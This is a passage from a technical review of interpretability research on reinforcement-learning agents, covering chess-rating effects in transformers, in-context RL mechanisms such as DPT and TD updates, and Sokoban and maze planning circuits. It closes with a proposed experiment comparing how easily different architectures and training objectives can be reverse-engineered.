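The moves were mainly forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. For all four pieces, it rose with each step up in rating.

Average depth can increase because later heads have more effect, even if early heads have as much effect as before. Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have an effect of 1, for an average depth of 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3, the average rises to 4 with no change in layer 2. Similarly, Litman found that one head in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect on forks at all ratings, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential on knight forks as the rating rose, and accounted for 30 per cent of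 the total effect at a rating of 2500. One of these, head 5.2, attends along knight moves, often from a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could fork it.

The network also becomes more confident in good moves as the rating rises, which might have produced the same pattern. To check this, Litman measured the most probable blunders in the same positions. These lost between a third and more than half of their probability as the rating rose, but their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. A measure without ablation, based on the layer by which a fork's logit reaches 75 per cent of its final value, showed a similar trend.

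The shift was no larger for harder puzzles. Relative to the best other move in the position, it was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices, it was indistinguishable from zero. This is evidence against the idea that higher ratings simply make the network look further ahead.

Litman's measure uses a single move's logit, so it counts a head that raises every move's logit equally, even though this has no effect on play. Part of the shift could come from such shared changes, since it appears even for quiet moves and blunders. Repeating the analysis with the difference between the fork's logit and another move's would remove them.

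The ablations also do not show why head 5.2 matters so little at low ratings. It might fail to detect the fork, or it might detect it and write a result that later layers do not use. Copying the head's output from a run at rating 2500 into a run at 700 on the same board would help distinguish these explanations. If the fork's logit rose sharply, the later layers could still use the information, and the low rating would be acting at or before the head. Maia-3 would be a harder test for the probes of Jiao and colleagues, because the rating is present before the network has computed anything about the board.

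## Transformers that learn a task from their own recent experience

Karvonen's chess networks used the moves so far to estimate how strong the players were. An agent can similarly use its own history to work out which task it faces, for example where a hidden goal is. Its actions then improve from one episode to the next while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. The context has to include rewards, because the agent could not tell from observations and actions alone which attempts had succeeded.

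### Two ways to train such an agent

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on the learning histories of other agents. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything each agent did, from its first attempts to its last. The transformer learned to predict each action from the history $h$ before it and the current observation:

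$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_t \log P\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $n$ numbers the tasks. This is behavioural cloning of a learner instead of a finished policy. The context has to span several episodes, because the recorded policy hardly changes within one, so a transformer with a short context could predict well just by copying it. Over a longer stretch the policy improves, and accurate prediction requires anticipating the improvement. Laskin and colleagues also trained the same network on expert play, which shows no learning. It did poorly on a task with ten levers of unknown value. Algorithm Distillation learned this task, even when the researchers moved most of the reward to levers that had seldom paid in training.

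Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) to predict the best action directly. Each training example contains a set $D$ of past transitions (state, action, next state and reward) from one task, a query state $s$ and the best action in that state. The researchers can supply the best action because they know the task during training, but at run time the model has only $D$ and $s$.

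With unlimited data, the ideal output is

$$p(a \mid s, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,\pi^*_\tau(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the best policy for task $\tau$. This is the mixture from the chess section, with tasks in place of ratings.

Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If the context shows one press of the left button, which was rewarded, the left button is the better one with probability 0.8, so an ideal DPT chooses it with probability 0.8. A second rewarded press of the left button raises this to 0.94. Algorithm Distillation would instead reproduce whatever the recorded learner did after one or two rewards. If that learner was slow, its probability of choosing the left button might have risen only from 0.50 to 0.52.

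Sampling from DPT's output also makes it explore, although nobody trained it to. After one payment, it still tries the right button a fifth of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that a slightly modified DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling, an established method that draws a plausible task and acts as if it were the real one. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that the actions in $D$ depended only on what the recorded agent could have observed. It doesn't show how the network computes its outputs.

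In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tested DPT in a 10 by 10 room with an invisible goal. Given data from random exploration with an average return of 1.1, DPT obtained 61.5. Algorithm Distillation did worse with random data, which they attribute to its being trained to improve on the policy in its context, but not necessarily to go straight to the best one.

### Past rewards instead of a requested return

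In both methods, past rewards guide the agent as evidence about which actions lead to reward. Neither method takes a requested return. In the example, if the left button's recorded reward changes from 1 to 0, the ideal probability of pressing left falls from 0.8 to 0.2. A researcher can therefore edit one past reward and trace the effect of the change, much as Bloom changed the return-to-go (RTG) in MemoryDT.

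The two edits differ, though, because an RTG of 0 specifies failure as the target, while a context full of zeros only leaves the agent without information about where the goal is. MemoryDT responded to an RTG of 0 by walking to the wrong object, but the user of a DPT has no direct way to request mediocre play.

### Learning the layout of a new environment

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained DPTs on two kinds of navigation task and studied how they choose actions. One is an open 5 by 5 grid with an invisible reward. The other is a tree-shaped maze with seven levels and up to 127 positions, with the reward at the end of one branch. In the maze, the agent can stay where it is or move to the left child, the right child or the parent. The agent sees each position as ten random numbers, which are new in every environment but similar for neighbouring positions.

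The networks have three layers, four heads per layer and a width of 512. Each memory token holds one complete transition from an exploratory walk, and a query token with the current state comes last. Memory tokens cannot attend to the query, so what they compute cannot depend on which state it contains.

In the grid, the agent reached nearly its maximum return after finding the reward once. When the context contained only a roundabout route to the goal, the agent took the shortest route in over 60 per cent of simulations, compared with 2 per cent by chance, so it must do more than repeat a remembered path.

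To see whether the network had learned the layout, Fang and Rajan compared its activations for different positions with the true distances between them, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure Takagi applied to GPT-2. The match improved as the context grew and was closest in layer 2. A two-dimensional projection of the activations was shapeless after one transition but looked like the grid after 250. Neighbouring positions have similar inputs, which raises the score, but this similarity is the same at every context length, so it cannot explain the improvement. Removing all the rewards barely changed the result in the grid, so the network seems to learn the layout separately from the goal. In the tree, the network captured the main branches but little fine detail.

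The agent has to rebuild this layout in every environment because it isn't stored in the weights, yet the layout comes out much the same each time. Fang and Rajan correlated the activations for the same grid position in different environments. With a short context, the activations for all positions looked alike. With a longer one, matching positions were clearly more similar than non-matching ones, even though their input numbers were unrelated. A likely reason is that actions have the same effect in every environment. For example, an agent that tries to move up but stays put must be at the top edge. This would also explain why positions are easiest to decode in the corners.

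These findings rest on similarity between activations, so they don't show that the network's choices depend on this organisation.

### Tests for values and for planning

Fang and Rajan conclude that the agent uses neither standard model-free nor standard model-based reinforcement learning. Model-free methods often learn the value of each state. With one reward at the goal, that value is $\gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of actions to the goal and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. In the grid, linear probes could decode this value from the query token, but they decoded a version based on straight-line distance more accurately. The agent cannot move diagonally, so for a goal two cells up and one across, $d$ is 3 but the straight-line distance is 2.24. Fang and Rajan therefore infer that the probes were picking up position instead of value. In the tree, the probes worked only within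 two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent from the root.

The probes make it unlikely that the agent chooses actions by reading a simple value off its current state. They don't rule out every model-free method, since some learn action preferences without any state values. The researchers also didn't change the decoded value to see whether the action changed.

To test for planning, the researchers blocked the query token's attention to every memory token that contained a given state, one layer at a time. Blocking the states between the agent and the goal did not impair the agent's choice. Those states also scored low on a gradient-based measure of influence. That measure compared the real context with one that had the actions removed, so it could miss information that comes only from states or rewards.

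The blocking test is good evidence against a search that retrieves the route at decision time. But the memory tokens could already have combined the route's intermediate steps, and blocking the query's attention would not undo that. Some model-based methods also plan in advance by updating stored estimates from remembered transitions, and Fang and Rajan's own account of the tree includes such a process.

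### Heading towards the goal in the grid

The algorithm they propose for the grid has three steps:

1. The memory tokens exchange information about neighbouring transitions and place their states in a common coordinate system.
2. The query token compares its own position with the goal's and computes the direction to the goal.
3. The network picks the action closest to that direction.

If the agent is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 3), the direction is $\arctan(2/3)$, or about 34 degrees above horizontal, so the agent moves right. With no walls, moving this way always shortens the remaining route, even through cells the agent has never visited.

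The evidence for the first step comes from attention patterns and probes. Attention between memory tokens is mostly local in layer 1 and more spread out in layer 2. By layer 2, probes can read both position and goal direction from the memory tokens as well as from the query. The probes were tested on environments that were new to them but came from the transformer's training set, so this is a weaker test of generalisation than it first appears.

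The second step has causal support. Blocking attention to tokens near the agent or near the goal hurt performance in layer 2 but not in layers 1 or 3, so the agent needs information from those tokens in layer 2. It is still an inference from the probes that this information is a pair of coordinates and that the network turns it into an angle. A direct test would be to shift the decoded position of the goal and check whether the agent heads for the new place.

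### Marking the path in the tree

In the full tree of 127 positions, the best action is to return to the parent everywhere except at the goal and at the six positions on the path from the root to it. Fang and Rajan propose that memory tokens mark the transitions on this path before the query arrives. At decision time, the model checks for a marked token that contains the query's current state. If there is one, the model reads the correct turn from it. Otherwise, it returns to the parent.

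A hypothetical walk through a smaller tree shows how this could work. The root, A, has two children, B (left) and C (right), and the reward is at E, the right child of B.

| Token | Transition | What it can contribute when the agent is at A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, left, to B | contains the right action, but came before the reward |
| 2 | B, right, to E, reward 1 | shows that B leads to the reward |
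| 3 | E, parent, to B | does not contain A |
| 4 | B, parent, to A | can be marked as on the path, and its reverse is "left" |
| 5 | A, right, to C | contains A but is off the path |

Each token can read only from earlier ones, so token 1 cannot contain information about the reward. Token 4 can get from token 2 the information that B leads to the reward, and from token 1 that B is A's left child. It can then store the mark and the reverse action. In the last layer, the model can choose left from the query at A by reading only token 4.

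Probes on the real network could decode both the mark and the reverse action from memory tokens. The mark became decodable in earlier layers near the goal and far from it, but only in later layers at distances in between, where more transitions have to be joined. Fang and Rajan tested what the query depends on by forcing its last-layer attention onto chosen tokens while the agent was on the path.

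| Tokens the query may read | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|
| All those containing the current state | none |
| Only those on the path, moving towards the goal | none |
| Only those on the path, moving away from it | none |
| Only those off the path | worse |

By the last layer, tokens about the current state contain enough information for the agent's choice. The researchers had already selected the right tokens, so the test does not show that the network uses a mark to find them. A stronger test would copy a memory token's activations from one context into another with the same walk but a different reward location. If the agent then turned towards the reward location from the first context, the stored information would be driving its choice.

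Fang and Rajan also cite the agent's behaviour as evidence that it infers reverse actions. In states first seen after the last reward, the agent did better than tabular Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each state and action. But the walk starts at the root, so it visits every state on the path to the reward before reaching it. Any state first seen later is off that path, and the best move there is to the parent. The default of moving to the parent would be enough to explain the advantage, so the probes are better evidence.

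The detailed analysis covers the best network from several training runs for each task. In the tree task, the coarse layout and the weak influence of intermediate states also appeared in a six-layer network and in a network trained on inputs without spatial similarity.

### Temporal-difference learning in the forward pass

A separate line of work proposes that transformers run a standard algorithm, temporal-difference (TD) learning, inside their layers. TD learning adjusts a state's estimated value towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) studied value estimation alone, with no choice of actions. If $\phi_j$ is a vector describing state $j$ and its estimated value is $w^\top \phi_j$, one update over $n$ transitions is

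$$\delta_j = R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j, \qquad w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{1}{n}\, C_l \sum_j \delta_j\, \phi_j$$

where $C_l$ sets the step size. Wang and colleagues found weights that make each transformer layer perform exactly one such update, using linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each memory token contains $\phi_j$, $\gamma\phi_{j+1}$ and the reward. The weights turn the reward entry into the current error $\delta_j$, while the query token accumulates the value estimate with its sign reversed.

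In a simple example, state A leads to B with no reward, and B ends the episode with a reward of 1. Each state has its own entry in $\phi$, the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the step size corrects each error fully.

| After layer | Error at A | Error at B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

If each layer performs one TD update and each state has its own value entry, the reward's influence moves back one step per layer. A three-layer network could then carry value only three steps from the goal, but the root of Fang and Rajan's tree is six steps away, so this mechanism cannot explain how their agent acts at the root. However, it would produce values that are readable only near the reward. Fang and Rajan found this pattern with their probes, so that result alone does not rule out TD-like updates.

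### From possible weights to trained weights

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network to estimate values in small, randomly generated tasks. The layers shared two weight matrices, and training could change every entry in them. After 4,000 tasks, the weights, averaged over 30 training runs, closely matched the construction up to scale. Because the weights of a network this simple specify its whole computation, the match is stronger evidence than a probe could provide.

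The evidence also comes from a very favourable case, because the input already places each state beside its discounted next state and the training used TD errors. When the researchers kept the state vectors or the transition probabilities fixed across tasks, in-context TD did not appear. Their theory of training covers only one layer, and it shows that weights of a certain form keep that form during training, but not that training leads to that form.

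Later work has extended the theory more than the evidence from trained networks. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, in linear transformers that reuse one layer, the TD weights minimise a training loss as the number of layers grows without limit. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) has a similar result for transformers that perform the updates through generated steps. Minimising the loss doesn't imply that these weights are the only solution or that training will find them.

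In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) constructed weights that let a transformer with ordinary softmax attention run a version of TD. Their convergence proof requires each state to place most of its attention on transitions from that same state, more than 95 per cent when $\gamma$ is 0.9. The weights of their trained networks resembled the construction, but the researchers had fixed some entries in advance and showed the weights from the point in training when the resemblance was greatest. This shows that training can pass close to the construction, but is weaker evidence that training settles there.

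Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, move from estimating values to improving a policy. They construct weights for SARSA, which applies TD to the values of actions, and for an actor-critic update. Networks trained to output the same updates as the construction recovered its weights. This shows that a transformer can learn the algorithm from a teacher, but it doesn't show that one would discover it when trained only to choose good actions. The network outputs new policy parameters, which a separate program uses to act.

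Fang and Rajan's agent has softmax attention and MLP layers, and it was trained to choose correct actions without ever having to output a value, so finding a different algorithm in it would not contradict the TD results. In both accounts, memory tokens hold intermediate results that the query later uses. The TD construction stores prediction errors, while the proposed tree algorithm stores marks and directions. Researchers could test which of these a trained agent's actions depend on by probing its memory tokens for both kinds of result, then editing each kind separately.

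## Whether sequence-model agents are easier to reverse-engineer than actor-critic networks

Nearly all the agents described so far learned by predicting actions in recorded or labelled data. Reinforcement learning more often produces actor-critic networks, which learn from the results of their own play and are usually convolutional when their input is images. If sequence-model agents were easier to understand, that would be a reason to prefer them even where they play no better.

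Neel Nanda, who works mainly on language models, suggested that a small transformer might be the easiest kind of game-playing agent to reverse-engineer. He expected transformers to represent discrete logic more naturally than convolutional networks do, and he expected attention to make the flow of information easier to follow. He called this a fuzzy intuition and held it weakly.

Alex Turner gave a more concrete reason in 2023, in the comments on Joseph Bloom's study of the obstacle-avoiding agent. Turner was supervising work on a maze-solving network whose architecture he called "mech-int-ungodly". It had sixteen convolutional layers (the published paper counts 15), took pixels as input and had no running residual stream to split into contributions from attention heads. Bloom asked about the pros and cons of studying each type of agent, and whether the two types might contain analogous circuits.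 Neither of them had compared the two types on the same task.

### What a transformer makes easier

Without normalisation, the difference between two of a transformer's logits is a sum with one term per component. Turner's network has three blocks, each with a convolution and a pooling step followed by two smaller groups of layers whose outputs are added to their inputs. Contributions therefore add up within a block, but the next block transforms the total, and more nonlinear layers follow before the action logits, so the logit for "left" has no separate term for an early channel.

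This advantage shrinks as transformers get deeper and more effects become indirect, as Bloom found when tracing the return-to-go (RTG) through MemoryDT.

A transformer also keeps each input at its own position, so researchers can change one past reward or one early observation and trace the effects. Convolutional networks allow a similar edit at one place in an image, but they lack a separate position for each moment in time, a difference that matters most in memory tasks. VPT, the Minecraft agent, has a position for each frame but not for individual objects within it, such as a tree or a villager.

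A decision transformer's most distinctive advantage for reverse-engineering is its return-to-go (RTG) input, which specifies how much reward the agent should aim for. Researchers can vary the RTG, and any activation that changes along with the behaviour is a candidate for the mechanism. This helps only if the network responds to the RTG, which some of the robot controllers barely do. Many sequence-model agents have no RTG. Conditioning on a return also gives researchers more to explain, since the obstacle-avoiding agent has three modes of play and Bloom's trace of head 1 covers only one of them.

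Finally, transformer researchers share good software. Bloom wrote that the gridworld study would not have been possible without TransformerLens, a library for recording and editing a transformer's activations. Such software saves time, but this advantage reflects where programmers have put their effort, and better libraries for convolutional networks would remove it.

### What a critic and a spatial map make easier

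An actor-critic network outputs a value estimate, which a decision transformer lacks. Suppose an agent walking down a corridor would move forward whether or not there was an obstacle five squares ahead. Its action does not reveal whether the network has detected the obstacle. But if its value estimate is 0.8 without the obstacle and 0.6 with it, some part of the network has detected it. *Understanding RL Vision* used the value output in this way to sort the things a convolutional agent detected by whether they raised or lowered the estimate.

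The critic's value estimate can reveal something about the policy only if the actor and the critic share layers. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained their simulated-robot controllers with a separate critic network, so a researcher would learn nothing from its output about what the controller had detected. Even with shared layers, the actor may not use everything the critic uses.

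Convolutional networks are also easier to inspect for a reason unrelated to the critic. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere in an image, so each channel of its output is a map whose positions correspond to places in the image. A researcher can sometimes recognise what a channel tracks by looking at this map. Spies and colleagues, by contrast, needed sparse autoencoders to find the features for individual connections in their maze transformers.

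### A goal that researchers could move

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the network that Turner had mentioned. An earlier project had used PPO to train it to reach a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. Predictions of whether it would reach the cheese, based on three distances such as the one from the cheese to the corner, were right in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would.

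About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of activations. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them tracked the cheese. To test these 11, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the most likely action changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. It changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. It still changed in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels must carry a little information about something else.

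Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, but the control was only partial. For each target square, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would follow an entire ten-step direct route only 2.6 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

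Steering vectors gave similarly uneven results. Subtracting the difference between activations with and without cheese made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so. The study located a goal inside the network and showed that it affects the agent's behavior, but did not explain how the later layers turn that goal into a route.

### Plans that researchers could read and change

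In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The Sokoban agents that researchers have examined are actor-critic networks with a design called DRC. They have three recurrent convolutional layers of 32 channels each, which keep activations from one moment to the next and run three times before each action.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. A probe that read only the 32 activations at that square did almost as well as one that also read the eight squares around it. The network therefore stores its plan for each square in the activations at that square.

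They then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. They used 200 levels with a long and a short route for the agent, and 200 with a long and a short route for a box.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random directions | Box takes the long route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
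| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions had the same typical size as the trained ones, and their success rates varied widely between sets. The result for boxes in the first layer is therefore much weaker than the others. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, the plan they decoded became a better predictor of its later behavior. They also describe the agent searching forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, but they base this on examining individual levels.

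Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found weights that carry out such a search in another DRC network (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) introduced that network and showed that extra thinking time helps it most on levels with long solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues needed no probes, because many channels each represent movement in one direction. If the "push right" channel's activation is high at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there.

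Take a row of five squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The plan is to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network builds it in stages:

1. Weights that read the image activate the "push right" channel at square 1, beside the box, and at square 4, beside the target.
2. Recurrent weights copy this activity one square forwards, from 1 to 2, and one square backwards, from 4 to 3. The two halves now meet.
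3. Negative signals at the target and behind the box stop the plan from spreading too far.

A wall also produces a negative signal. The same recurrent weights spread this signal back along the plan, erasing the moves that lead to the wall. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger route is active. In one test level, both routes stayed active when Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights responsible for this suppression.

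Their ablations support the division of labour. Stopping the 59 path channels, out of 96 in total, from carrying information between steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because ablating a random 37 of the path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. Editing the channels for box movement produced a chosen alternative action 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for editing along probe directions. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent.

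Knowing which weights extend plans also let the researchers test the effect of multiplying them by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 level. Four other networks, trained from different random weights, had the same kinds of channels and weights. The account is still partial because 21 channels have no label. The researchers also say that the critic likely counts the active squares in the path channels.

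### Comparing the results

The table sets these studies beside four of the sequence-model cases.

| Agent | Input | Size | Main methods | What researchers found | Did interventions support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoider (decision transformer) | integer codes | 1 layer, width 128 | logit sums, weights, ablation | rules for obstacles and the goal | yes, in single positions |
| MemoryDT (decision transformer) | one-hot codes | over 1 million parameters | embeddings, decoys, direct edits | a direction for the instruction | yes, but the circuit is unknown |
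| Terry (maze transformer) | list of connections | 19 million parameters | sparse autoencoder, patching | a feature for each connection | yes, mainly when adding connections |
| VPT (mostly imitation) | pixels | 250 million parameters | ablation, attention maps | a head that affects attacking | logits changed, play barely did |
| Maze policy (actor-critic) | pixels | 3.5 million parameters | reading channels, resampling | maps of the goal's location | yes, with partial control |
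| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues (actor-critic) | symbols | 3 layers of 32 channels | linear probes | a plan for each square | yes, strongly in the last layer |
| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues (actor-critic) | one coloured pixel per square | 3 layers of 32 channels | reading channels and weights | the plan and much of how it forms | yes |

The most complete account of a multi-step mechanism in the table is of an actor-critic network, the Sokoban agent. How the maze transformers choose a route is still unknown. The Sokoban result shows that neither actor-critic training nor a convolutional design makes a network impossible to reverse-engineer.

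It doesn't show that actor-critic networks are easier, either. Sokoban suits the DRC design unusually well. Every square of the board has its own place in every layer, and a push affects only neighbouring squares, so a small set of weights can represent a move. A network that controls a robot from its joint angles has no such grid. Taufeeque and colleagues could also build on two earlier studies that had found plans in networks of the same design, while much of the work on decision transformers came from one or two people.

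### Architecture and training are separate choices

Sequence-model agents are usually transformers and learn to predict recorded actions, while actor-critic agents are usually convolutional networks and learn to increase reward. Either architecture can be trained with either objective. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes a transformer inside a deep Q-network, which learns the values of actions. VPT learned first by imitation and then from reward. The Generals.io agent was a transformer trained by self-play, and most of its heads had no clean interpretation, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee an easy analysis.

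*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025), a student project, comes close to isolating the effect of architecture. Its agents, trained on the platform game CoinRun, include an ordinary PPO agent and a PPO-trained transformer with actor and critic outputs. The transformer scored higher on a measure of how cleanly its data fall into clusters, 0.42 against 0.34. But it also received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and an agent with that bonus and no transformer scored 0.39. The clusters also came from a separate network trained on the frames each agent had seen, so they show where the agents went but reveal little about how either one chooses its actions.

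The training objective alone could affect how easy an agent is to reverse-engineer. An actor-critic network generates its own training data, which changes as the network improves. Nanda guessed that this leaves behind "vestigial organs", circuits that were useful early in training and no longer do anything. He proposed training a second network to copy the finished agent's logits, then checking whether the copy is cleaner. A decision transformer might avoid such remnants, but it has to imitate both clumsy and skilled episodes, so it may contain more mechanisms that are still in use.

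### How inputs, size and normalisation distort the comparison

Bloom's one-layer agent received three integers per cell. Turner's network received a 64 by 64 image and had to find the walls and the cheese before it could use them. Part of the difference in how hard they were to reverse-engineer must come from this extra work, which a transformer would also have to do if given the same image. Input format also complicates comparisons with the Sokoban agents. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their input as an RGB image, but each square is a single pixel, so its colour is little more than a code for an object.

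Comparing agents with roughly similar inputs can even reverse the expected order. Among the agents that work from full images, the convolutional maze policy gave clearer results than VPT. But VPT has about 70 times as many parameters and plays a far more complicated game, so this comparison is no fairer than the one between Bloom's agent and Turner's.

Normalisation is a less visible confound. Suppose that two components write $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ to the final residual stream, and that an action's logit depends only on the first coordinate. Without normalisation, the logit is 3, and removing the second component changes nothing. If the network instead divides the stream by its length, a simplified form of layer normalisation, the length is 5 and the logit is $3/5 = 0.6$. Removing the second component then reduces the length to 3 and raises the logit to 1, even though that component contributes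 nothing to the first coordinate. Bloom avoided such effects by removing normalisation. The DRC network's linear image encoder also simplified analysis, by letting Taufeeque and colleagues multiply several layers of weights into one, but neither simplification results from the training objective.

Bloom also tuned the one-layer agent to be interpretable, while Turner's team took a finished network from another project. Comparing the two therefore partly means comparing a model built for study with one that wasn't.

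### A two-by-two experiment

A limited search found no study that varied the architecture and the objective separately and then compared how well people could reverse-engineer the resulting networks. The closest study, by Wang and colleagues, compared six small recurrent and feed-forward designs on the same tasks. They used PPO for a pendulum and a running robot, and supervised learning for a driving task. They trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity, then measured how closely neurons matched distinct behaviours. One design, the neural circuit policy, had the best score on their most reliable measure in all three tasks, so architecture can matter even when the task and objective are fixed. But the objective changed only when the task did, so the study can't separate their effects, and the layers they examined had at most 20 units.

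The existing evidence mostly compares transformers trained by imitation with convolutional networks trained by actor-critic methods. Because these networks differ in both architecture and training method, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. These invented scores for how well researchers understood each network illustrate the problem.

| Network | Scores if architecture matters more | Scores if the objective matters more |
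|---|---|---|
| Transformer, return-conditioned | 80 | 80 |
| Transformer, actor-critic | 75 | 60 |
| Convolutional, return-conditioned | 60 | 75 |
| Convolutional, actor-critic | 55 | 55 |

The usual comparison uses only the top and bottom rows, which differ by 25 points in both columns. Using all four rows and averaging over the objective gives an architecture effect of 20 points in one column and 5 in the other.

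A suitable task would be a maze with moving obstacles, where the goal, walls and colours vary between episodes. All the networks should receive the same symbolic grid, showing only the current time step. The transformer would have one token per cell, and the convolutional network one position per cell. In the return-conditioned versions, the RTG would be an extra token or an extra channel with the same value in every cell. Those versions should learn from one shared set of recordings of actor-critic agents, covering both architectures and several skill levels.

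Researchers would then match the networks for parameter count and success rate, fix the training length in advance, and train about ten of each kind from different random weights. They should leave normalisation in place, then repeat the experiment without it to measure its effect. Because the actor-critic networks don't take a return as input, two further groups should learn by behavioural cloning from the successful recordings alone. These groups would show whether any benefit comes from imitation or from the return-to-go.

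The choice of measure could decide the outcome. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) found that decision trees looked more interpretable than MLPs when it measured how long a policy takes to run, but that MLPs could look better when it measured a policy's size. In the running-robot task of Wang and colleagues, one recurrent design nearly tied for the best score on one measure and had the worst score on another. The experiment should therefore name its main measure beforehand and test what the explanations allow people to do:

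- **Prediction.** Analysts use their explanation to predict actions in new situations. If a model built only from the agent's behaviour is right 90 per cent of the time and the explanation is right 95 per cent of the time, the explanation has removed half of the remaining errors.
- **Control.** Analysts edit activations to send the agent to a new goal. Their success rate counts only so far as it exceeds that of random edits of the same size, and they lose points if the agent starts hitting walls.
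- **Diagnosis.** Some extra networks train with the goal always in one corner. Analysts who have seen them play only in such mazes must work out which ones will ignore a goal placed elsewhere. Bloom proposed testing interpretability methods on decision transformers through auditing games of this kind.

Every team of analysts should have the same number of hours and equally good software, and should work on all four kinds of network in a random order. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure how much practice people have with transformers. Some teams should work without seeing the critic's output or without being allowed to vary the RTG. If the return-conditioned networks lost their lead when analysts couldn't vary the RTG, their advantage would come from having a useful input to experiment with, and their internal mechanisms would be no simpler than those of the other networks.
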